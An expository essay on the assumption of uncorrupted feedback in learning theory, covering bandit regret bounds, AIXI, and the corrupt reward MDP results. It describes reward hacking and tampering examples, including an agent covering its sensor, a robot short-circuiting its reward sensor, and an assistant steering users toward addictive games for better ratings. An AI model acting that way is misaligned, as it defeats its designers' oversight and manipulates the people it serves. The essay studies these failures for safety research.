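# Assuming uncorrupted feedback in models of learning agents, and what the assumption costs

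## What does it mean to assume that feedback is uncorrupted?

A learning agent is a system, usually a computer program, that uses feedback to improve its behaviour or beliefs. Feedback is information about how well the agent is doing, such as a numerical reward, a label on a photograph, a judgement that one answer is better than another, a demonstration of the task or a piece of advice. The feedback channel is the physical or human process that produces this feedback and delivers it to the agent, such as a sensor and its wiring, a scoring program or a person filling in a rating form.

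Most mathematical theories of learning do not model the channel through which feedback reaches the agent. They assume that the agent receives the feedback its designers intended, or feedback that differs from it only by errors whose pattern the agent already knows. This is the uncorrupted-feedback assumption. Corruption is any difference between the feedback delivered and the feedback intended, whatever its cause, so the assumption still allows corruption that the agent already understands.

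### The loop, and a robot with two rooms

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, describe the basic arrangement as a loop in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. (This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can include whatever parts of the past still matter.)

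Suppose a cleaning robot chooses at every step whether to work in room A or room B, and can switch rooms without penalty. On the designers' scale from 0 to 1, a step in room A is worth 0.8 and a step in room B is worth 0.2, perhaps because room B is nearly clean already. These values are the true rewards. The robot instead receives the observed reward, which is the number its sensor produces. If the sensor is accurate, the observed reward equals the true reward, so the robot observes 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in room B.

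A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does, given everything it has observed so far. "Always go to room A" is a policy, and so is "try each room ten times, then stay in the one with the higher average". A hypothesis is a possible description of the environment, covering where actions lead and what feedback follows them. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to each hypothesis before it has any data.

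Theorists often score a policy by its regret. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines regret as the true reward a policy loses compared with an optimal policy that knows which environment it is in. Over 100 steps, a robot that always picks room A collects 80. The robot that tries each room ten times and then settles on room A collects 2 from room B and 72 from room A, or 74 in total. Its regret is 6, and stays at 6 however long it runs.

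Suppose the robot's sensor is faulty and reads 1.0 in room B, though it still reads 0.8 in room A. The same policy tries each room ten times and settles in room B. Over 100 steps its observed rewards add up to 98, which looks close to perfect, but its true rewards add up to 26. The regret is 54, and every further step adds 0.6.

### Four sources of error

That robot failed in an unusual way, which is easier to understand by comparing it with the other ways a modelled agent can fail.

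- Ignorance. Before its first visit to room B, the robot has no idea what the room is worth. More feedback is the remedy.
- Limited computation. An agent may have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out what to do. Sutton and Barto's example is a Rubik's cube: a person can know exactly how the puzzle works and fail to solve it.
- A hypothesis class that omits the truth. If every hypothesis the robot can entertain has the rooms staying equally dirty for ever, no amount of data will lead it to the hypothesis that room B fills with mud on Saturdays. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a reason to expect such omissions: the agent's model has to fit inside the environment that it models.
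- Corrupted feedback. The robot with the faulty sensor has explored both rooms, and comparing two averages is well within its powers. It is wrong because its readings are wrong.

The uncorrupted-feedback assumption removes the last of these by definition, because the standard model has no way to express a broken sensor. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, trace this to a double use of the reward. In an MDP, the same number serves as evaluation, which measures how good a policy is at the intended task, and as feedback, which the agent learns from. If the faulty robot is modelled as an ordinary MDP, room B is worth 1.0, and a robot that moves in there for good is behaving optimally. Describing its behaviour as a failure requires a second reward function, which the formal model of corrupt reward by Everitt and colleagues adds.

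Corrupted feedback and a hypothesis class that omits the truth belong on the list as separate sources of error, though they can occur together. If the sensor is broken and all of the robot's hypotheses assume it is accurate, the hypothesis class does omit the truth. Adding the missing hypothesis would normally fix this, but it is not obvious that it would help here, because the robot would get a reading of 1.0 both from a faulty sensor and from an accurate sensor in a room truly worth 1.0.

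### Where the assumption sits in five kinds of model

In an MDP, the assumption is about the reward. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". They add, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that it is critical for the rewards to indicate what the designers really want, and warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose. This is advice to designers, and the mathematics of the MDP starts after they have followed it.

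In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from examples labelled with answers, and the assumption is that those labels are correct. Success is usually measured by how well the algorithm agrees with further labels from the same source. If the person labelling photographs always mistakes huskies for wolves, an algorithm that learns the same mistake has a measured error rate of zero.

The assumption can enter Bayesian updating in two places. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis *h* by the likelihood P(*e* | *h*), the probability of the evidence *e* if *h* is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It treats *e* as certain from then on, and it takes the likelihood, which is its whole theory of how evidence comes about, as given. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski rejects treating evidence as certain when it concerns what a system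 ought to do. He argues that if no perfect measure of success exists, then no perfect feedback exists either, so the agent cannot treat any feedback as absolute.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward signal. It watches someone perform the task and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour. The assumption of uncorrupted feedback is then an assumption about the demonstrator. According to *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), the standard methods assume that the demonstrator rationally optimises the true reward. A common relaxation treats the demonstrations as approximately optimal, which allows for mistakes, but only of a kind the modeller has described beforehand.

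Assistance games come closest to giving up the assumption. In these models, a human and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the machine treats the human's choices as imperfect evidence about it. The machine still needs a likelihood that connects what the human does with what the human wants. Kumar and colleagues point out that it cannot learn this likelihood from data, because the true reward never appears in the data, so the designers have to choose the likelihood in advance. If they choose badly, the agent may exploit the gap between the reward it has inferred and the real one. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent of this type that systematically misinterprets one human action in one state as a wish to stay in that state, and so greatly overvalues the state.

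The assumption has a strong and a weak version. Ordinary reward learning and supervised learning use the strong version, in which the feedback the agent receives matches what the designers meant. Models that learn from human behaviour use the weak version, which allows a discrepancy provided that its form is known. This is an improvement wherever the error model is roughly right, but it is still an assumption about the feedback channel that the agent cannot independently check.

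### What researchers have called it

In *REALab*, Kumar and colleagues describe a simulation platform, built at DeepMind, in which agents can interfere with their own feedback. The platform was designed to drop what they call the "secure feedback assumption", which is that nothing the agent does can make the observed reward differ from the true one. They keep the "accurate feedback assumption", which is that the feedback the designers supply represents what the designers want.

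A well-known boat-racing game shows why one might distinguish secure feedback from accurate feedback. An agent trained on the game's score learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The feedback was secure, since nobody had tampered with the scoring program, but it was inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues still count this as corruption, along with broken sensors and hijacked reward channels, because in each case the agent receives a number other than the intended one. This broad usage suits questions about what an agent can learn from its feedback. The narrower terms are more useful for questions about how to build the channel, because protecting the scoring program from tampering doesn't fix a badly chosen score.

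Ghasemi and Crowley call the assumption "Dogma 4", adding it to the three that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticised in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024): modelling environments rather than agents, treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and presuming that reward maximisation can express every goal. (Ghasemi and Crowley list these three incorrectly, but their argument doesn't depend on the list.) The fourth dogma is that feedback is "an exogenous, immutable ground truth provided by the environment". In symbols, R_obs(s, a) ≡ R\*(s, a), which means that the observed reward is identical to the true reward for every state s and action a.

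The assumption that feedback is uncorrupted differs from the third dogma, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can believe that a reward function captures everything the designers want from the robot and still doubt that the sensor reports that function's values.

Dogma 4 also combines several claims. A sensor miscalibrated at the factory is exogenous, in that it lies outside the agent, and it may be immutable to the agent, but it is not a source of truth. Securing a channel against interference is therefore not enough to make it reliable, and a theory that drops only one of the claims will miss some failures. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that the dogma is usually reasonable in physical simulations. Their criticism and the results they prove concern feedback from human evaluators who may be lazy, biased or hostile.

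### Noise, systematic error and tampering

The harm from corrupted feedback depends heavily on the kind of corruption. Ghasemi and Crowley write each evaluator's feedback as the sum of the true reward, a systematic bias, and random noise. The two-room robot example shows why the bias and the noise need to be treated separately.

Suppose first that the sensor is right on average but noisy, with a typical error of 0.3 on any single reading. One visit to each room could easily mislead the robot. After 100 independent readings in each room, the typical error of each room's average is 0.03, much smaller than the true gap of 0.6 between the rooms. Random noise slows learning, but most reinforcement learning methods already allow for it, so a theory can include noisy rewards and still assume uncorrupted feedback.

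Systematic error does not average out. The faulty sensor reads 1.0 in room B on every visit, so extra readings only make the robot more confident in a false value. If the robot knew that its readings in room B were 0.8 too high, it could subtract the excess, and the corrected feedback would satisfy the assumption. The damage comes from errors that are both systematic and unknown. People make such errors too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the worry that human evaluators will form false beliefs about what an AI system did in a complex task, and then give sincere feedback on something that did not happen. Asking more evaluators would not help much if they all had the same misleading view.

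Tampering is corruption that the agent itself causes, by acting on the channel or on the people behind it. A robot that learns to hold a clean white cloth in front of its sensor gets an excellent reading in either room. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), studies when tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent because interfering with its reward process serves the objective it already has. The channel can also be a person. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that steers its user towards addictive games, because a hooked user is easier to predict and please, and so gives higher ratings. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, attributes the problem to the agent learning its reward function from a human while it is already maximising that function, which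 makes the human's feedback another thing to optimise.

Tampering differs in practice from other corruption of feedback because it can get worse as the agent becomes more capable. A sensor's miscalibration doesn't depend on how clever the robot is, but a more capable agent will more easily find ways to interfere with its feedback and more readily recognise that doing so increases its reward.

Tampering is not always easy to distinguish from systematic error. In another example from Everitt and colleagues (2017), a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The first time, the robot causes this by accident. By the fiftieth time it looks like a strategy, although the physical event is the same. A robot that lets dust collect on its sensor is even harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled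 way to separate active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions under which the channel works. They measure how much corruption occurs under a given policy and compare it with a baseline. The two-room robot is a simpler case because the fault in room B exists whether or not the robot goes in. The robot chooses how often to expose itself to the bad readings, but it does nothing to the sensor that produces them.

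## What does the assumption make it possible to prove?

With an accurate sensor, the robot's choice between two rooms is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, gives a random reward with a fixed average, which the agent can learn about only by choosing that arm. The robot loses reward whenever it checks the worse room, but if it stops checking too early, a run of unlucky readings can leave it in the worse room for good. The rule of visiting each room ten times and then settling has this weakness when the readings are noisy.

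### A bandit algorithm with a guarantee

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a guarantee for an algorithm called UCB1, which never stops checking but checks less and less often. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".) Applied to the robot, the rule as set out in Cesa-Bianchi's slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* is:

1. Visit each room once.
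2. At every later step *t*, give each room an index: its average reading so far, plus a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *T*), where *T* is the number of visits to that room.
3. Go to the room with the higher index, record the new reading, and return to step 2.

The bonus is large for a room the robot has rarely visited and shrinks as the robot visits it more. Suppose that at step 1,000 the averages match the true rewards of 0.8 for room A and 0.2 for room B. If the robot has visited room B 20 times, room B's index is 0.2 + 0.83 = 1.03, against 0.92 for room A, so the robot visits room B again. If it has visited room B 30 times, room B's index is 0.88, and the robot stays in room A.

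For two arms whose averages differ by Δ, the theorem limits expected regret after *n* steps to at most

8 ln(*n*)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

The gap between the rooms is 0.6, so after 100,000 steps the limit is 153.5 + 2.6, or about 156. A robot that spent the whole time in room B would lose 60,000. Doubling the run to 200,000 steps adds only about 9 to the limit. The limit holds even if the robot isn't given the gap in advance, and it holds for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. It can't be improved much, because Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret in this problem must grow at least logarithmically.

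The proof bounds the number of mistaken visits to room B. UCB1 can choose room B only if at least one of three conditions holds: room A's observed average is below its true mean by at least room A's bonus, room B's observed average is above its true mean by at least room B's bonus, or room B's bonus is still more than half the gap. By a standard inequality (Chernoff–Hoeffding), the first two are so rare that they add only a small constant to the count, however long the run. Room B's bonus falls to half the gap after 8 ln(*n*)/Δ² visits, about 256 here. At 0.6 lost per visit, that gives the 153.5.

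In this proof, a room's mean is the mean of its readings. Auer and colleagues don't require the readings to be independent, only that each reading's expected value, given the earlier readings from the same room, equals the room's mean. The proof doesn't use what a room is worth to the designers, so the theorem limits regret in observed reward. Extending that limit to regret in true reward requires the uncorrupted-feedback assumption.

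The same is true of much stronger bandit theorems. Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* covers algorithms that choose partly at random and whose regret bounds hold for any assignment of rewards to arms, however those rewards are generated. These bounds don't protect against a hostile sensor, because they also measure regret in the rewards delivered.

### Learning to predict any computable environment

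A bandit has no changing state, so the robot's visits have no lasting effects. Bayesian theory covers a far wider range of environments. A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, and predicts with the mixture, the average of their predictions weighted by their current probabilities. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates as follows. If the true environment is on the list and every hypothesis has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones with probability one.

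The reason is easiest to see in an environment with no randomness, which Leike (2016) works through in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the agent always guesses the outcome to which its mixture assigns the highest probability. Each wrong guess means that the mixture assigned the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole history at least halves. That probability can't fall below the prior of the true hypothesis, which has predicted every outcome correctly. If the prior was 1/1,000, the agent can guess wrong at most nine times. In a random environment the wrong guesses don't stop, because no agent can reliably predict a fair coin, but the agent's probabilities still approach the true ones.

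Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction applies this to a list of every computable environment, with more weight on those that a short program can generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that predictions then converge in any computable environment, even predictions about the infinite future. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* describes the presence of the true environment on the list as an "essential assumption", which becomes less restrictive as the list grows. (Logical induction, a later theory, does not make this assumption.) A robot with Solomonoff's list can learn that room B fills with mud on Saturdays.

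*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure a program's length. Approximating the theory with a computable method doesn't solve the problem, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. The computability objection seems decisive against using Solomonoff's method as an actual program. The objection about the choice of language is weaker when the task is only prediction, because changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, though that constant can be large. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) makes a related reply to the charge that priors are subjective, which is that agents with different priors come to agree under well-defined conditions.

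When the agent acts as well as predicts, the guarantee covers only the policy it follows. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the future reward from its own policy converges to the correct value. The agent may still be wrong about actions it hasn't tried, and if it underestimates their reward, it may never try them.

None of this prediction theory requires uncorrupted feedback. If the sensor always reads 1.0 in room B, a Bayesian robot that keeps visiting will learn to predict 1.0, and the prediction will be correct. Leike treats sensor noise as another source of randomness in the environment. The assumption matters only when someone treats an accurate prediction of the reading as an accurate estimate of the room's value. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski makes a similar complaint, that Solomonoff-style theories guarantee good predictions of sense data but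 offer no comparable guarantee when the feedback is about the hypotheses themselves.

### AIXI, and the one number it trusts

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions. At each step the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. It then takes the first action of a policy that maximises

E[γₜ*r*ₜ + γₜ₊₁*r*ₜ₊₁ + …],

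where the expectation is over a mixture of all computable environments, given everything the agent has done and received so far. The discount weights γ keep the sum finite, usually by counting later rewards for less. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable. Its purpose is to describe how a learner with no limit on computation would behave.

AIXI assumes very little, but it does assume that the reward in its percept is the quantity worth maximising. It can doubt its observations, because its hypotheses include environments in which the camera shows a clean floor whatever the state of the room. It can also be as uncertain about future rewards as about anything else. But when a reward arrives, AIXI adds its value to the sum unchanged. A hypothesis is a set of probabilities for percepts, and the true reward is not part of any percept, so no hypothesis can express the idea that a reading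 of 1.0 was really worth 0.2.

This assumption is easy to overlook. In his thesis, Leike lists four assumptions common in reinforcement learning: that the agent can observe everything relevant, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can recover from any mistake, and that the environment is computable. He keeps only computability. The list does not include the assumption that the reward is uncorrupted, although he warns in the same chapter that a sufficiently capable agent could modify its own reward mechanism.

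### Accurate feedback does not prevent every failure

Suppose room B has a door that locks behind the robot. UCB1 begins by visiting each room once, so the robot gets trapped in room B, where it earns 0.2 a step. Over 100,000 steps, it earns nearly 60,000 less than it would have in the other room. Every reading is accurate, but the theorem of Auer and colleagues doesn't apply because it requires both rooms to remain available.

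A better algorithm can't always avoid such traps. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use an environment in which the first action leads permanently to either "heaven", where every step gives a reward of 1, or "hell", where every step gives 0. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment, and the agent can't tell which one it is in until it has acted. Whatever policy it follows, its expected regret grows by at least half a point per step in one of the two. But Leike shows that in environments that allow recovery from mistakes, regret per step shrinks towards zero for Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

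AIXI can fail because of its prior even where there are no traps. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which can make an agent follow almost any fixed policy, such as "always work in room B". They add a hypothesis that matches the ordinary mixture while the robot stays in room B, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it leaves. This hypothesis gets most of the weight, and the ordinary mixture gets a small share set by a number ε. While the robot stays, the two make identical predictions, so no reading can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the robot expects leaving to give an average future reward of at most 0.09 a step. Room B gives 0.2, so the robot stays.

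The agent keeps earning 0.6 less per step than it would in room A. Its predictions about room B are accurate, as the convergence theorem implies, and its prior still gives every computable environment positive weight. UCB1 solves the same two-room problem easily, because its bonus for room A grows until it has to check that room, however bad the prospects look.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a standard of intelligence only relative to the choice of universal Turing machine. With a badly chosen prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure of intelligence that Hutter had developed with Shane Legg. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that no policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is optimal in this sense.

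The dogmatic prior is hard to rule out on principle, though Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine behind it unnatural. With ε = 0.1, a program for the ordinary machine needs only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. A rule that allows only machines with short translations into one another would therefore still allow many dogmatic machines with simple policies.

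### What carries over to corrupted feedback

The best defence of the idealisation rests on these failures. Leike makes a similar argument for ignoring limits on computation, which is unrealistic but removes one difficulty so that the others become visible. Unlimited computation would make chess trivial, but an agent in an unknown environment would still have to decide how much to explore. Assuming trusted feedback likewise leaves traps and bad priors in place, and a theorist can study them without wondering whether corrupted feedback caused the failure.

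The assumption can also be defended on logical grounds, because uncorrupted feedback is the special case of corruptible feedback in which the amount of corruption is zero. A design's worst result over all sensors can't be better than its worst result over accurate ones. A design that fails with an accurate sensor therefore has no guarantee that covers sensors in general, and we can reject it without a theory of corruption. Lower bounds on regret carry over for the same reason, so the logarithmic growth that Lai and Robbins proved unavoidable remains unavoidable when some sensors may be faulty. Work on the off-switch game, a model of a machine that can stop a person from turning it off, also starts by assuming that the person makes no mistakes.

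However, "fails in general" has to mean "has no general guarantee", not "fails on every channel". If a sensor swaps the readings of the two rooms, a robot that always prefers the lower reading will do well with that sensor and badly with an accurate one. Its failure with the accurate sensor shows that it isn't a general solution, but someone who knew that the sensor swapped readings would still be right to use that robot.

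Conversely, success with accurate feedback doesn't imply success in general, because a larger set of channels can contain worse cases. The design that does better with accurate feedback can even do worse with other feedback. A robot that picks its room by tossing a coin loses 0.3 a step on average, whatever its sensor reads. Because UCB1 finds the room with the highest reading, it loses almost nothing per step with the accurate sensor, but if the sensor reads 1.0 in room B, it settles there and loses nearly 0.6 a step.

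The inference is valid if we prove the theorem for accurate feedback and separately establish that the feedback is accurate. For a simple sensor in a closed room, that may be enough. But the second step is harder than it looks, because the feedback has to be accurate wherever the agent ends up, and the agent uses the readings to choose where to go. Suppose a building has 100 rooms, each with a true value below 0.9, and the sensor is accurate in 99 of them but always reads 1.0 in the last. An inspector who tests a few rooms at random will usually find nothing wrong, while a robot running UCB1 for long enough will spend nearly all its time in the room with the bad readings.

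## Can an agent tell from its feedback that the feedback is corrupt?

The theorem of Auer and colleagues still holds when the sensor in room B is stuck at 1.0, because it is about readings. The average reading is now 0.8 in room A and 1.0 in room B. Room B has become the better arm, the gap is 0.2, and the theorem limits how often UCB1 visits room A. Over 100,000 steps, the expected number of visits to room A is at most

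8 ln(100,000)/0.2² + 1 + π²/3 ≈ 2,307.

The robot therefore spends at least 97,693 steps in room B on average and loses 0.6 of true reward on each. Its expected true regret is at least about 58,600, compared with 60,000 for a robot that never left room B. Its regret in observed reward is at most about 461, or less than 0.005 a step, so someone who saw only the readings would conclude that the algorithm was working well.

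A longer run makes the result worse, because UCB1 chooses room A less and less often. After 200,000 steps the true regret is at least 118,500 out of a possible 120,000. The bound that limits visits to the worse room when the sensor is accurate now limits visits to room A, the better room. The robot's occasional returns to room A can't reveal the mistake, because the readings there are accurate.

### Two explanations for the same readings

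UCB1 has no way to suspect its sensor. A Bayesian robot can suspect it, provided that the designers put a faulty sensor on its list of hypotheses. Suppose the list has two entries:

- Room B is good. The true rewards are 0.8 in room A and 1.0 in room B, and the sensor is accurate in both.
- Room B's sensor is faulty. The true rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and the sensor reads 1.0 in room B regardless.

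Both hypotheses predict a reading of 0.8 on every visit to room A and 1.0 on every visit to room B. Their likelihoods are equal whatever the robot does, so Bayesian updating never changes the ratio of their probabilities. A robot that starts 90% confident that room B is good will still be 90% confident after a million readings.

The robot still has to choose a room, and its choice depends on its prior. If *p* is the probability that room B is good, a step there has an expected true reward of *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2, which is more than 0.8 when *p* is above 0.75. A robot that starts with *p* = 0.9 moves into room B permanently, and one that starts with *p* = 0.5 stays in room A permanently. With the missing hypothesis added, the robot can doubt its sensor, but it can't find out whether the doubt is justified.

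Some faults are easier to catch. If the sensor returned 1.7 on a scale that stops at 1, or alternated between 1.0 and 0.3 in a room the robot knew was not changing, the robot could infer a fault, because no accurate sensor could produce those readings. A person who looked at the floor of room B could also tell whether the sensor was right, but only by using evidence from outside the sensor. If the sensor is stuck at a believable value, the robot can't detect the fault from the readings alone.

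### A model with two rewards

Everitt and colleagues built a model that can express the difference between a good room and a faulty sensor. Their corrupt reward MDP has these parts:

- a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
- a transition function T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
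- a true reward function R\*, which gives the true reward of each state;
- a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent receives there.

The observed reward in state *s* is then

R_obs(*s*) = C_*s*(R\*(*s*)).

For the faulty robot, C leaves the true reward unchanged in room A and replaces it with 1.0 in room B. The agent never sees R\* or C, so its policy can depend only on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed.

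The model leaves out noise, since a state returns the same reading on every visit, and it represents tampering as a move to a different state. A robot that holds a white cloth over its sensor has entered the state "cloth over the sensor", where the reading is 1.0 whatever the room is worth. The corruption function is fixed from the start, and the robot changes only which part of it applies. This works for studying what an agent can learn, because the cause of a bad reading makes no difference there. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to replace the sensor or retrain the robot.

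Everitt and colleagues represent the agent's uncertainty with a class of corrupt reward MDPs. The agent knows the class but doesn't know which member is the real environment. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret across all members of the class.

The two hypotheses about room B form a small class of this kind. Always choosing room A loses 0.2 a step if room B is good, and always choosing room B loses 0.6 a step if the sensor is faulty. Spending a quarter of the time in room B loses 0.15 a step in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss, however long it runs. With trustworthy readings, a learner could bring its regret per step down towards zero.

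### The No Free Lunch theorem

If the class is large enough, even a figure like 0.15 is out of reach. Everitt and colleagues prove what they call a No Free Lunch theorem, after a 1997 result by Wolpert and Macready about optimisation. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy, every starting state and every length of run,

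worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

So the cleverest possible learner can improve on the worst possible one by at most a factor of two. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image of itself:

1. Take any environment in the class and replace each true reward *r* with 1 − *r*. Then alter the corruption function so that every state gives the same reading as before. The result is also in the class, because the class contains every reward function and every corruption function.
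2. The agent gets the same readings in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step.
3. The best policy in the mirror image is the worst policy in the original. It follows that the agent's regrets in the two environments add up to a fixed total, which is the difference between what the best and worst policies earn in the original.
4. At least one of the two regrets must be half that total or more. Choosing the original environment with the biggest difference between best and worst gives the theorem.

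In the two-room case, the true rewards in the original environment are 0.8 for room A and 0.2 for room B, and the sensor reads 0.8 and 1.0. In the mirror image, the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, but the readings are the same. Over 100 steps, a robot that always picks room A has a regret of 0 in the original and 60 in the mirror image, and a robot that always picks room B has the reverse. A robot that tosses a coin at each step has an expected regret of 30 in each. Because the readings are identical in the two environments, no way of using them can bring the total regret across both below 60.

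The rooms differ most when one is worth 1 and the other 0. The difference then adds up to 100 over 100 steps, and the coin-tossing robot loses 50 on average, whichever room is better. No policy for two rooms has a lower worst-case regret than a coin toss, which ignores the sensor.

With more rooms, the problem is worse than the factor of two suggests. Suppose the robot can move freely between 100 rooms and the sensor reads 1.0 in all of them. Over 1,000 steps, there is at least one room where the robot spends at most 10 steps in expectation. If that room is worth 1 per step and the others are worth 0, the robot's expected regret is at least 990 out of 1,000. Because the class contains every environment, it contains one like this for any policy the robot might follow.

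Avoiding suspicious rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues' house robot, which gets its maximum reward reading in the shower, could bake cakes instead. But as far as it can tell, the reward for baking may be corrupt and the reward for showering correct.

As the paper acknowledges, this result comes almost entirely from allowing any corruption function, which leaves the observed reward with no connection to the true one. It would be surprising if an agent could learn anything under that premise. An engineer could reasonably refuse to worry about the mirror image of the two-room building, since it needs a sensor that is wrong in both rooms by exactly the amounts that preserve the readings. However, the proof doesn't use every possibility. One environment and its mirror image are enough to force a regret of half the difference between the best and worst policies there,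 so an engineer has to exclude one of every such pair to escape the argument entirely. The engineer can't use the readings to decide which one to exclude, because they are the same in both.

The most natural restriction is to assume that every reading is within some small distance ε of the truth, but Everitt and colleagues reject it because all of their examples violate it. The boat that circles in the lagoon gets a high observed reward and no true reward, and the reading in room B is off by 0.8. The assumption would solve the problem, because the room with the highest reading would be at most 2ε worse than the best room.

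### Agents that know their feedback may be corrupt

The paper's second negative result concedes much more to the agent. Everitt and colleagues limit the corruption by assuming that some states are safe, with rewards that are always accurate, and that at most *q* of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent knows which states are safe. They also assume an environment that is easy in three respects:

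- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more.

The condition on high rewards rules out cases where only one state has any reward and a fault makes that reward appear to be zero, like the rest. The paper acknowledges that agents in practice often can't stay where they are. Because the result is negative, assumptions that favor the agent make it stronger.

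Two idealised agents face this environment. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, while the CR agent (for "corrupt reward") maximises expected true reward. The CR agent has a prior over the whole class, knows that up to *q* risky states may be corrupt, and treats each observed reward only as evidence of the state's true reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings, and assistance games are one approach to building a CR agent.

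The theorem is that for any number *n* of risky states, and any *q* from 2 to *n*, there is a class satisfying all of these assumptions in which both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step. With 100 risky states, the regret is 0.99 per step, and it cannot exceed 1.

In the paper's illustration, a state numbered 6 looks best to both agents. The construction in the proof shows how this can go wrong with six risky rooms, each able to have a true reward of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1:

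| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The RL agent visits every room and settles in room 6, which has the highest reading. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, its true reward from then on is 1/6 per step, which is 5/6 less than the 1 it could earn in room 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, and the true rewards are the same six numbers as the readings in a different order, so high rewards are as common as the assumptions require.

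The CR agent knows that two rooms may be corrupt and doesn't value readings for their own sake, but after visiting every room it still has to use its prior to choose one. If it chooses room 6, it does exactly as badly as the RL agent. If its prior makes perfect scores suspect and it chooses room 5 instead, it loses 5/6 a step when rooms 1 and 5 are the corrupt ones. If it chooses room 1, which has the lowest reading, it loses 5/6 a step when the sensor is accurate everywhere. The readings are the same in all these environments, so more exploration can't help the agent tell which one it is in.

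The safe rooms don't help, because a reading taken in one gives information only about that room. In the construction, the safe rooms are all worth the minimum, so the agent can't do well by staying in one. The theorem requires that, in at least one environment, the CR agent's prior leaves it with a single favourite after it has seen every reading. Almost all priors meet this condition.

A Bayesian could object that worst-case regret is the wrong test. The CR agent is by definition the best possible agent on average over its own prior, and the proof uses the one environment where its best guess is most wrong. The average loss can be much smaller. Suppose the robot knows that the readings swap the true rewards of exactly two of the six rooms, and that each of the 15 possible pairs is equally likely. Room 6 is then still the best choice, with an expected true reward of 5/6. The robot expects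 to lose 1/6 a step by going there, a fifth of the worst-case figure.

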